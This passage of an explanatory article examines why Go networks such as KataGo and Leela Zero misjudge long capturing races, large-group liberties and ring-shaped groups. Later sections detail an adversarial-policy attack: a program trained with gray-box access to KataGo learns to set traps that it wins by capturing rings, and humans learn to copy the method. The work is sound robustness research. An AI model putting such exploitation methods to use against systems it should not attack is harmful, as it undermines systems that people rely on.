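# How Go-playing networks misjudge capturing races and the liberties of large groups

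## Liberties, capturing races and how a Go network judges them

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Computer programs overtook the best human players in 2016 and 2017. The strongest programs combine a neural network with a search through possible moves, but in a few kinds of position the networks make errors that an intermediate amateur would avoid. They can miss that a very large group of stones can be captured, they misjudge long fights in which two groups race to capture each other, and they rate a group whose stones form a ring as safe when it isn't. David Wu, who wrote the program KataGo, described strong Go programs in Scientific American as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

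### The rules that matter for capture

Players place stones on the intersections of the lines, called points, and the stones stay there unless the opponent captures them. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group; diagonal contact doesn't count. The stones of a group share their liberties and are captured together. Players also use "group" more loosely, for stones that merely work together, but capture depends on the strict sense, which *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) also uses.

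A liberty is an empty point next to a group of connected stones. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four, and two stones side by side there have six. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. This is true however large the group is, and losing forty stones usually loses the game.

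An eye, an empty space that a group encloses, helps protect the group. An enemy stone placed in a single-point eye would have no liberties of its own, so the opponent can usefully play there only as the last move, once every other liberty of the group is gone. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because filling one eye would always leave the other open.

### The arithmetic of a capturing race

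Two neighbouring enemy groups often both lack two eyes, and neither can escape. Go players call this a semeai, or capturing race. Müller's *A Generalized Framework for Analyzing Capturing Races in Go* informally defines it as "a race to capture between two adjacent groups that cannot both live".

In the simplest capturing race, neither group has an eye and no empty point touches both groups, so each move removes one enemy liberty. *Semeai 101* (antti, 2021) starts with a race of four liberties against four. If Black moves first, Black captures White on the seventh move, which is Black's fourth. White has made only three moves by then, so Black still has one liberty. If White moves first, White wins by the same margin.

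Give Black a fifth liberty and the order of play stops mattering. White can go first and still comes up one move short.

| Black's liberties | White's liberties | First to move | Winner | Capture on move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Black | Black | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | White | White | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | Black | Black | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | White | Black | 8 |

The player to move wins a capturing race if their group has at least as many liberties as the enemy group. The rule is the same at any length, so long races are easy for people once the liberties are clear. Nakamura (2009), in *Counting liberties in Go capturing races*, composed a whole-board problem that comes down to 22 liberties against 21. At that point a person can see that the side with 22 wins whoever moves first, although playing it out takes more than forty further moves.

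Shared liberties, empty points that touch both groups, change the count because a player who fills one also takes a liberty from their own group. In antti's example, Black has five liberties and White has seven, and three of these are shared. If all the liberties were separate, White would win the race even if Black moved first. With three shared, White wins only by moving first. If Black moves first, the fight ends with only two shared liberties left. Filling either would put the player's own group in atari, so neither player does, and both groups stay on the board, which is called seki.

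A formula for whether the attacker can win a capturing race goes back to work Müller began in 1999 in *Race to Capture*. In Nakamura's version, Δ is the attacker's lead in unshared liberties and S is the number of shared liberties. When neither side has an eye and S is above zero, the attacker can win by moving first if Δ ≥ S − 1. In antti's example, White has four unshared liberties against two, and the groups share three, so Δ and S − 1 are both 2 and White just meets the condition.

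An eye also helps its owner in the race. The opponent has to fill all the shared liberties before playing in the eye, so those points count only for the group with the eye. antti shows a position with four visible liberties against seven in which the real count is four against four. Some liberties also take more than one move to fill. In one of Nakamura's positions White has three liberties, but Black would fall into atari by filling one immediately and must first play a protective move, so the three count as four. A good player therefore estimates how many moves the capture would take, which can differ from the number of empty points.

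### Policy, value and self-play

Leela Zero and KataGo both descend from AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the program's one neural network, which has two outputs. The policy gives a probability for every possible move (the 361 points, plus passing). The value is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win. AlphaZero is a later version of the same method that also plays chess and shogi, and programs built this way are called "AlphaZero-style".

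Training starts from random numbers and uses no human games. The program plays against itself and runs a search before each move. Afterwards, gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce an error that, leaving out a small penalty on large weights, is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_m \pi(m)\,\log p(m)$$

Here *z* is the result of the game (1 or −1) and *v* is the network's value for the position. π(*m*) is the share of the search that went to move *m*, and *p*(*m*) is the policy's probability for that move. The value output learns to predict results, and the policy output learns to predict each move's share of the search. The improved network then guides the search in the next batch of games. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

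In this procedure, the network is given no definition of a liberty and no method for counting a race. It learns whatever helps to predict self-play games, and positions that rarely arise in those games contribute very little to the error.

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero's network. Leela Zero is an open-source replication of it, which volunteers trained over several years on their own computers. David Wu's program KataGo follows AlphaZero's method but changes enough details to surpass ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication, with about a fiftieth of the computation (Wu 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). One change is that the network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point. KataGo's network also receives some liberty counts as input, which Leela Zero's does not.

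KataGo became the strongest open-source program. Its networks have names such as b40c256, which means 40 blocks of layers with 256 channels (numbers stored per point), according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated that a network of this size plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe when it chooses moves from its policy alone, and much better than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move.

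### How the search divides its attention

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Go has about 10^170 legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn, so no program can try every continuation. AlphaZero-style programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each visit starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The program adds that position, runs the network on it once, and uses the resulting value to update the averages along the path. When it has used its allotted visits, the program normally plays the most-visited move.

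The rule that picks the path is PUCT. At each position in the tree, the program follows the move *m* with the highest score:

$$V(m) + C \cdot P(m) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(m)}$$

*V*(*m*) is the average value of the positions the search has examined so far after move *m*, from the viewpoint of the player choosing the move. *P*(*m*) is the move's policy probability, or prior. *n*(*m*) is its number of visits, *N* is the total number of visits for all moves at that position, and *C* is an exploration constant. The second term is a bonus for rarely visited moves, but it is proportional to the prior, so it grows very slowly for a move with a very low prior.

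Suppose the policy rates one good move at 0.001 and gives nearly all the remaining probability to a favoured move, which has received every visit so far. Let *C* be 1. An unvisited move has no average yet, so the program must assume a value for it, here 0.1 below the favoured move's. Since *n*(*m*) is zero, the good move's bonus is 0.001 × √N, which exceeds 0.1 only when √N > 100, or N > 10,000. Including the favoured move's own bonus, about 0.01 by then, raises the threshold to about 11,900.

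If anything, those constants understate how long the search takes to try the good move. Wu's paper sets *C* at 1.1 and lowers the assumed value of an unvisited move by up to 0.2. With these numbers, the search first tries the good move after about 33,000 visits.

What happens after the first visit depends largely on the value output. If it rates the good move highly, the move's average jumps and the search gives it many more visits. If it makes the same mistake as the policy, the move stays 0.1 behind while its bonus halves, because *n*(*m*) is now 1. The second visit then needs about 40,000 visits in total, the third about 90,000, and the *n*th about 10,000 × *n*². If the refutation needs another such move further down the same line, that move also isn't tried until its own position has had 10,000 visits. On this formula, the first move doesn't collect 10,000 visits until the total reaches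 about a trillion, so more search can do very little here, even though it helps enormously in ordinary positions.

Self-play has the same problem, with fewer visits per search. KataGo's main run in Wu's paper used at most 1,000 visits on its full searches, far too few for the move in the example. To compensate, the training procedure mixes random noise into the priors at the root, the position where the program is about to move. Wu found in informal tests that this wasn't always enough, since a good move found through noise might get a poor first evaluation and no further visits, so he forced a minimum number of extra visits on such moves. Both remedies act only at the root, but a mistake in a long race may occur many moves deeper.

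### The reach of a convolution

AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero use convolutional networks, as KataGo did for most of its history. A convolutional layer takes a set of numbers for each point on the board and computes new ones from the numbers in a small window around that point, using the same weights everywhere. The window is nearly always 3 by 3, so information travels at most one point in any direction per layer. After ten layers, the numbers at a point can depend on stones up to ten points away.

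Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that Go suits convolutional networks partly because the rules define liberties through adjacent points, and a convolution works on adjacent points. This is true for checking whether a given stone has an empty point beside it, but the number of liberties of a whole group depends on which stones are connected.

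AlphaGo Zero's two networks had 39 and 79 layers in their main stack, and 18 are enough to cross the board, so raw distance isn't the obstacle. But a group of thirty stones might run up one side, turn and come back, so that its two ends lie three points apart. Whether an empty point at one end is a liberty of the stone at the other depends on every link in between, and if the network passes this information along the chain, the information advances by roughly one stone per layer. The network also has to avoid counting an empty point twice when the point touches two stones of the same group. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post, Wu noted that a few layers suffice for a small shape like the ring of stones around a one-point eye, which is also extremely common in the training games.

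Wu's own design partly gets around the limit. A few of KataGo's layers compute the average and maximum of certain values over the entire board and feed the results back to every point. In shorter test runs, networks without this feature took about 1.6 times as long to train to the same strength. A board-wide average can show that a big fight is going on somewhere, but not which stones belong to which group.

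Ladders offer some early evidence that Go programs have trouble at long range. In a ladder, one player chases a group with repeated ataris, sometimes across the whole board. Beginners learn to read ladders in their first weeks, but AlphaGo Zero learned them surprisingly late in training. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and Guei, 2025) cites ELF OpenGo as a very strong program that often mishandled them. Because ladders involve many moves as well as long distances, these cases don't show how much of the trouble comes from the network and how much from the search.

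By September 2026, KataGo was training its newest networks as transformers, according to its public training site. In a transformer, any two points on the board can exchange information within a single layer.

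## Large groups and long capturing races in Leela Zero and KataGo

Go players knew about two of these faults several years before anyone trained a program to exploit KataGo. Leela Zero sometimes missed that its opponent could capture a large group on the next move, and strong programs in general misjudged long capturing races. KataGo's extra inputs seem to have fixed the first fault but not the second.

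### Missed captures

Issue 877 on GitHub, where Leela Zero's developers tracked problems, collects positions in which the network fails to detect that a large group is in atari, or that a certain move would put it in atari. Ordinary code can check this almost instantly by starting from any stone in the group, visiting each connected stone once and listing the empty points beside them. Wu thinks the network never learned a general procedure like this, and instead learned layers of rules of thumb that work almost all the time but have gaps wherever a case is rare in the training games.

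Many such gaps are possible with large groups because they can take so many shapes. Four connected stones can form only 19 shapes, counting rotations and reflections separately, while twenty can form about 23 billion. KataGo's main run in Wu's paper produced about 241 million training samples, so a network trains on only a tiny fraction of the possible large groups. It can judge a shape correctly without having trained on it, but if it misjudges a shape that never comes up, training can't correct the mistake.

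A thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* (2019), describes a typical case. In a handicap game against PhoenixGo, another strong program, Leela Zero's network 203 estimated its winning chances to be as high as 90%. It did not account for the danger of an atari that filled one of its own liberties. After the opponent's reply, Leela Zero would need a protective move, because the opponent could now use a stone that had seemed dead. The player who posted the game raised the search to 10,000 playouts (roughly the same as visits), but the error remained.

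That is one position from one player, and the replies offered two competing explanations, which nobody tested. Bill Spight, a regular on the forum, thought the program had probably not encountered this kind of situation in training, or had misplayed it there. Someone else argued that Leela Zero could find the sequence but had no reason to prefer it, since the program is designed only to win, by any margin.

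A month later Pippen, in *Some Questions about Lizzie/LZ*, asked whether a move that Leela Zero rated above 80% must be playable even if the program recommended another. Uberdude, a British 4-dan amateur, expected the rating to drop sharply once someone played the move and let the search continue. Uberdude wrote that Leela Zero could show "atari blindness" at more than 100 playouts in positions where even a near-beginner often wouldn't. Another player, moha, suspected a defect in Leela Zero's training that involved ataris and the legality of moves. If moha was right, some of these errors came from one project's mistake and are weak evidence of how hard liberties are to count.

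### What each network receives as input

Leela Zero's input consists of 18 planes, which are board-sized grids of zeros and ones. Eight planes mark the current player's stones, now and at the seven previous time steps, and eight mark the opponent's in the same way. The last two show whose turn it is. No plane gives liberties, so the network has to compute them from the positions of the stones.

KataGo's network, in the version that Wu describes, also receives 18 planes, but most of them hold different things:

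| Number of planes | What they mark |
|---|---|
| 1 | Points that are on the board (KataGo also plays on smaller boards) |
| 2 | The current player's stones and the opponent's |
| 3 | Stones whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties |
| 1 | Points where the ko rule, which bars repeating a position, forbids a move |
| 5 | The last five moves |
| 3 | Stones that a ladder can capture, now and one and two turns ago |
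| 1 | Moves that catch the opponent in a ladder |
| 2 | Each side's areas that stay safe however many moves in a row the opponent plays |

Ordinary code counts the liberties and marks every stone of the group accordingly. If a winding group of forty stones has its last liberty in a far corner, the stone at the opposite end is also marked as in atari, so the network doesn't have to pass this information along the chain one layer at a time.

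Wu, who posts on the forum as lightvector (2019), replied in Pippen's thread that the best network designs of the time had difficulty counting the liberties of large groups. When he supplied liberty counts as input, the program stopped overlooking that a group was short of liberties, as far as he could see. The problem had affected only large groups, often with arms in many directions like a sea urchin. He added that a program with these inputs could still miss clever tactical moves or misjudge whether a group was alive.

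This is a developer's impression, not a measurement, although he had trained such networks himself. In a related experiment in his paper, he removed all the game-specific inputs and two small adjustments to how KataGo passes. Training then took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the liberty planes from that of the ladder planes, and it measures playing strength, not how often either network misses an atari.

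### Literal and fighting liberties

Because some liberties take more than one move to fill, even a perfect count of empty points wouldn't always show who wins a race. Wu calls the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group its "fighting liberties." In one of his examples, a group has two literal liberties but three fighting liberties, because the opponent needs an extra move to connect stones before safely filling one of the two.

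The number of fighting liberties also depends on which fight is being counted. In another of Wu's examples, a group might have four fighting liberties against one enemy group and six against another, because two of the liberties only help in the second fight. A ko can also stop the count from being a whole number. In a ko, two players could capture single stones back and forth forever, so the rules make a player move elsewhere before retaking. The number of moves needed for the capture then depends on what else is happening on the board.

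Training rewards the network for predicting who wins, which favors estimating fighting liberties over literal ones. Wu therefore finds it less surprising that Leela Zero has no exact method for the literal count. KataGo's input planes supply the literal count up to three, which is enough to show whether a group is in atari. But in Wu's first example, they would mark the group as having two liberties when capturing it takes three moves, and the network would have to estimate the difference itself.

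KataGo can miss a capture despite its liberty planes, as it did in a self-play game that dhu163 (2021) posted in *a rare katago l&d issue* ("l&d" stands for life and death). Black missed a chance to kill White's big group and later resigned. The killing move would have gained two critical liberties for a Black stone. In analysis, KataGo put White ahead by 30 to 50 points until dhu163 had played the variation out to the end, when the estimate swung to Black. This is a single case, and dhu163, an amateur 2-dan, rated the problem as probably professional level, so an intermediate player would have missed it too.

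### Why long races strain the network and the search

Wu explained the fault with ring-shaped groups in a post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*. He mentioned that large capturing races can also be hard for programs, but said that this was a different problem. Programs can misjudge a long race even when there is no ring on the board.

KataGo's liberty planes help little here because they only mark groups with three or fewer liberties. In Nakamura's race of 22 liberties against 21, neither group is marked at the start. If the side with 22 moves first, the first mark appears after move 35, and the capture comes on move 41. Before the first mark appears, the network must infer both counts exactly from the stones. An error of one liberty in 21, about 5%, can reverse the winner of the race and usually of the game, though an error that small would be acceptable in almost any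 other estimate in Go.

The search could correct the network by playing the race out, but the number of playouts it needs climbs quickly with depth. Uberdude gave a rough figure for ELF OpenGo when commenting on a game that tchan001 posted in *Anyone have any short games where ELF resigns*. If ELF needed 300 playouts to find the opponent's strong reply when it was the next move, it might need 10,000 to see it five moves earlier. That is about a doubling per move, which over twenty moves would bring the total to some 300 million playouts, and a race of 22 liberties against 21 is about twice that long. The extrapolation is only an illustration, because Uberdude was describing an impression of missed replies in general.

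People avoid most of this work by counting a race once and updating the count when something changes. AlphaZero-style programs don't apply what they find in one variation to the next. As lightvector pointed out about ladders, another long-range weakness, the search has to solve the same ladder again in each of dozens or hundreds of variations. KataGo's hand-coded ladder planes remedy only that pattern. After dhu163's example, Wu wrote that search is surprisingly limited in its ability to fix a network's wrong raw judgment, whereas people adjust their judgment during a game as they read. This fits the behaviour of PUCT, which gives few visits to moves that the policy and value both rate poorly.

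Most reports of programs losing races in this way are anecdotal. Spight, for instance, described from memory a game review in which ELF missed a human player's win in a race of only moderate length, because the win depended on a clever move at the end. ELF detected the win only late in the actual play.

The December 2025 study by Shih and colleagues provides better evidence on how network and search interact, although it concerns life-and-death problems, not races. Their solver searches until it has proved whether a group can live, so they could compare the network's values with the proven results. Three of the seven problems they examined closely involve a rare pattern called ishinoshita, or something much like it. In ishinoshita, a player lets the opponent capture several stones, then plays into the space those stones leave and captures the opponent's stones in return.

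In two of these problems the network's value was badly wrong. Black can live in the first, but in one position along the way the network gave White a value of 0.99, almost a certain win. In the other, White lives by sacrificing three stones. The policy ranked the correct first move second, with a probability of 0.11, but the network rated the position after that move at 0.99 for Black, the losing side. The search gradually lowered that estimate to −0.95.

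The correction was slow. On the first problem, a standard version of the solver searched 522,342 positions. A second version stored the local patterns it had solved and reused the results wherever the same stones recurred, regardless of the rest of the board. It searched only 46,557 positions. The reduction on the other problem was nearly the same, about elevenfold. At least in these problems, the standard solver spent most of its effort re-solving local patterns it had already solved in other positions.

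Shih and colleagues suggest that training may have included too few such patterns, but they didn't test this by adding more. Their network is also tiny for a Go network, with 5 blocks and 64 channels, and they trained it only on life-and-death problems. KataGo's errors on the same positions could be much smaller.

### Training KataGo on one enormous race

Wu did try adding more, for problem 120 of Igo Hatsuyōron, a Japanese problem collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Huge groups fill the whole board and race to capture each other with no liberty to spare, and some early choices matter a hundred moves later. The problem also contains a hanezeki, a very rare kind of seki. A post in *AI & Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (2019) explains that learning the right moves inside the hanezeki requires also considering the liberties of the two groups outside it.

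According to Wu's 2019 post for Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked, all earlier programs, including KataGo's June 2019 network, almost completely failed to understand the problem. Thomas Redecker, one of three amateurs who had studied the problem for years, lists three obstacles on his website Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019): the design of neural networks doesn't suit large races, the networks had not been trained on shapes like these, and a program can't revise its basic judgment while it searches. Wu expected training on the problem to remove the second obstacle and make the third, and perhaps the first, stop mattering.

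Wu started from KataGo's strongest network and trained it for a week on 28 GPUs, using more than a third as much computation as the network's original training. About 70% of the self-play games began from the problem, and the rest were ordinary games. A sixth of the games on the problem began from its starting position and the others from positions in known variations, drawn from the amateurs' collection of more than 18,000. Wu gave KataGo no human opinions about the best move or the result. He also kept adjusting the points added to White's score so that each starting position was about even by KataGo's current estimate, so losing a single point could lose the game.

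KataGo learned how the hanezeki works in the first day or two. Even though most of its games started from this one problem, it then misjudged a race for much of the week. In one set of variations, which involved a ko, it predicted that Black would win the race and with it the game by a huge margin. For a time it avoided the hanezeki entirely when playing White and accepted losses of five to ten points in other lines. Eventually it found the White move that refutes Black's plan.

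By the end of the week, KataGo responded to single-liberty differences in the main fights, had confirmed most of the surprising moves that people had found, and had found new ones. *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (Cassandra, 2019) works through one of these, an atari at move 94 that has its full effect only at that moment. In one continuation, White makes a connection that gives up two liberties in the main race. Black can then give up two as well, so the race stays balanced while the score shifts towards White. This discovery alone cut Black's winning margin from three points to one. With the other new moves, KataGo's evaluation changed to a White win by one or two points.

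Wu reported that KataGo's estimates were still far off in some lines, and that in others it needed at least tens of thousands of playouts to settle on what seemed to be the right move. He called the experiment informal and ran it only once. The problem combines strange shapes with long races, so we can't tell from the improvement how much of the original failure came from each. The improvement is some evidence that a convolutional network can judge a long race to within one liberty, but a network might do that on a single problem by learning which points matter there, without getting better at other races.

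The amateurs later trained KataGo on the problem for 11 months. In February 2022, Igo Hatsuyōron 120 announced that they had "potentially" solved it, with a main line of 205 moves that White wins by one or two points, depending on an assumption about the starting position. KataGo found this line in under four months, and the line didn't change in the remaining seven, despite several attempts to push the program towards new moves. In his 2019 post, Wu had asked whether there was a more general remedy for large-scale fights, or at least one that took less computation than full self-play training on each problem. This longer run leaves both questions open.

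## How an adversary beat KataGo with cyclic groups

A cyclic group is a group whose stones form a large ring, usually around enemy stones. The ring gives the group no special protection against capture.

Wu recalled in RobertJasiek's thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the weakness was first discovered in about 2020 or 2021. He tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo, another open-source replication of AlphaZero, at the time, and all of them made the same misjudgments. In the thread that luigi started, he compared the fault to the networks' fault with ladders and mentioned the two-headed dragon, a ring that can live on two eyes that would be worthless in an ordinary group.

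Wu distinguishes this fault from the trouble programs have with ko and with long capturing races. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick*, a thread on the Online Go Server's forum, he explained that the network rates the ring as more alive than it is, whichever player owns it. Notable cases come up only every few years in top professional play, and they usually make the Go news. Wang and colleagues hadn't heard of the weakness when they began their work, and nobody knew that a player could create such positions in game after game.

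### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, the victim. KataGo used its b40c256 network from June 2022, the strongest that had a reliable rating at the time. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player, but it had "gray-box" access to KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position and use the outputs, but it had no access to the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. Anyone who downloads KataGo can run the network in this way. KataGo's network stayed frozen throughout, so it did not learn from its losses.

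The adversary trained much as KataGo had, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from positions on its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The adversary also needed a different search. An ordinary search chooses the opponent's moves the same way it chooses the program's own. The adversary's search used PUCT for its own moves but sampled KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy. Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo finds the one correct reply, and KataGo's policy gives that reply a probability of 5%. An ordinary search that found the reply would reject the trap. In the adversary's search, KataGo ignores the trap on about 95% of visits. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the trap's average value is around 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the adversary plays it.

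This model is exact only when KataGo plays without search. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns inside the adversary's search, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. They used the simpler model for the main results, even against a KataGo that searched millions of positions.

The researchers' first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early under computer scoring rules. They then patched KataGo to keep playing as long as it had a legal move outside its own secure territory, and attacked it again.

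The new adversary's network started with random weights and would have lost every game against a strong opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it on a curriculum, a series of gradually stronger victims. The first was an early KataGo network with only 6 blocks and no search. Each time the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. Once it reached the June 2022 network, Wang and colleagues gradually increased the victim's search, up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary had to win 75% of its games before each increase.

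The adversary's network had 6 blocks with 96 channels and needed about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needs per position. Training it took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor. KataGo's network took at least 15,881, so the attack used at most about 14% as much computation. The adversary played about a million training games, under 2% of KataGo's total, but games against a victim that searches deeply take a lot of computation.

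### From short liberties to rings

The adversary learned to build rings during training, without being told to by Wang and colleagues. Their Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, an amateur 6-dan, looked through games from different stages of training and found that the adversary had first relied on another trick.

After about 220 million training steps, the adversary consistently beat the June 2022 network playing without search. It got KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, then surrounded that group with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo often lost by filling one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, after which the adversary captured everything. The target group was usually not a ring.

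This looks a lot like Leela Zero's missed captures. KataGo made the mistake despite its liberty planes, which can mark a group as having two liberties but don't show that a connecting move will leave it with one. Search did fix the mistake, and the adversary's win rate was near zero against KataGo with 4,096 visits. This is probably because KataGo could usually save the group until the move just before the capture, so the search didn't have to look far ahead.

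From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly built rings. It still struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps, when it began to set traps in which KataGo made its fatal mistake several moves before the capture.

### One game in stages

The *Game analysis* page on the project's website gives Pelrine's commentary on a typical win. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and a slightly earlier version of the adversary played White with 600.

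White played poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. A strong human would also have had a large advantage with Black. On move 20, White began making a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal judgment this group was dead, meaning it couldn't escape or make two eyes. Elsewhere White mostly played close to the edges, which left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helped later, because KataGo was so strong in the centre that it treated moves there as safe to ignore.

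At move 74, White began using the "dead" stones to set up an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, it surrounded Black's stones in the top left and led KataGo to connect them into a ring, with White stones both inside and outside it.

KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. Pelrine thought the saving moves would be trivial for any human of KataGo's usual strength, and that even someone who had played for only a few months might find them. KataGo played elsewhere, and the ring could no longer escape. White won by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

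In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before the capture. Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth first. In another game on the same page, KataGo had 4,096 visits, and its estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. The estimate fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268 and was back below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. A ko fight during these moves may really have been changing the position, but the adversary's own estimates were much steadier.

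### Results against deeper search

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary at 600 visits per move against KataGo with different amounts of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
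| 10,000,000 | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The adversary did about as well against KataGo without the patch, so the patch clearly isn't what makes KataGo vulnerable. More search does help KataGo, but with 50 games per setting, the difference between 82% and 72% could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues also ran the ten-million-visit searches on 1,024 threads, which tends to weaken play at a given number of visits. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, and they estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human at around 128 visits.

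Pelrine also examined ten games that KataGo lost, looking in each for the last position from which it could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions with its original 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

These games came from an earlier adversary that had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The final adversary's traps took more moves to play out. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 games from the earlier setting. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million. It still chose a losing move in all five. PUCT gives few visits to moves with a very low prior, which could explain this.

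In all ten of the adversary's losses that Pelrine studied, KataGo had a ring or was one stone short of one. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn, but let KataGo save it. Some of these errors occurred because the adversary's low-compute model of KataGo predicted that KataGo would ignore the threat, when KataGo's search was about to find the defence. In the other six, KataGo broke the encirclement, often with moves that would have made sense anyway for a player finishing off a won game.

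### An adversary that loses to beginners

The adversary is a weak Go player overall, so its wins over KataGo point to a problem with cyclic groups rather than to greater skill. Tony Wang, a Go novice who led the study, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

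These games weren't quite a fair test, because the adversary's search treated its human opponents as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the adversary also does badly against some other versions of KataGo. Its results on smaller boards support their view, because it builds rings and beats KataGo only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

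### People learn the attack

Pelrine studied the adversary's games, then played the attack himself without a computer's help during play. He placed a small group for the program to surround, loosely surrounded the resulting ring, and secured the capture before the program defended. He also had to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

According to *Human games*, another page on the project's website, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on KGS. In the other game he captured the ring, but the program still had enough points to win. He also beat it when it started with handicaps of three, five and nine extra stones on the board. A professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent. In the nine-stone game, the program had several ways to save its ring but used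 none of them.

Pelrine also beat KataGo when it played at 100,000 visits with a newer network that Wu had trained for a tournament. This suggests the attack didn't depend on the particular network the adversary had trained against.

Weaker players had some success too. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one poster got a KataGo program to give up a large group but still lost, because the group wasn't worth enough. A later post reports a win against a KataGo program limited to 50 playouts. That is far less search than Pelrine faced, but the players in the thread had quickly worked out the method from the published games.

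A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* pointed out that some of the credit for these wins belongs to the computer that found the strategy. The post's author replied that chess players also use computers to prepare for opponents and still get credit for winning. Whoever gets the credit, the attack can't depend on one exact sequence of moves, because a person could learn it as a general plan and adapt it to new games.

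### Other Go programs

The adversary did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which had up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which had 80,000. Its search still used KataGo's policy to predict their replies, so its predictions would often have been wrong.

The same commenter took these low rates to mean that the problem was specific to KataGo. Tony Wang replied that the adversary's wins against both programs also came from capturing rings. He pointed out that a person who beat the world's top-ranked player in 3.5% of games would be among the best 250 or so in the world. The adversary loses to weak amateurs, so it could hardly have won that often without exploiting a flaw. Pelrine had also beaten Leela Zero by hand at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against it at 4,096. The commenter withdrew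 the objection.

Wu replied with a more direct test. To win a whole game, the adversary must first get its opponent to build a ring, and a program that plays differently from KataGo may avoid this by accident. Wu instead gave Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo positions with rings already on the board and looked at their policy and value outputs. He wrote that all three "very massively misevaluate" the positions, just as KataGo does. He didn't say how many positions he tried, but if the errors were as large and consistent as he describes, the low win rates are mostly due to the adversary having been trained against KataGo's particular style of play.

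Tony Wang also mentioned a video in which two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, misjudge similar test positions. He cautioned that this didn't prove anyone could create such a position against them in a real game. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that Go enthusiasts have since used the attack to beat FineArt and the open-source program Sai.

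## Why cyclic groups are misjudged, and what retraining changed

Wu thinks the networks count a ring's liberties or eyes more than once. Cutting the ring removes the error, which fits his idea, but the evidence from inside the networks doesn't show that they count this way. When retrained, KataGo soon learned to beat the adversaries it trained on, but each time researchers could train a new one that won with a slightly different ring.

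### Counting around a ring

A 3 by 3 convolution passes information only between neighbouring points, so a network needs many layers to compute a total for a long group. In the forum post that luigi quotes, Wu gives a simplified version of the method he thinks the networks learn, which is to start anywhere on the group, walk along it in every direction adding up liberties or eyes, and stop at the ends. Each layer performs one step of this walk. For example, if a total of three liberties reaches a stone from the east and the stone has one empty point beside it, a total of four is passed to the west.

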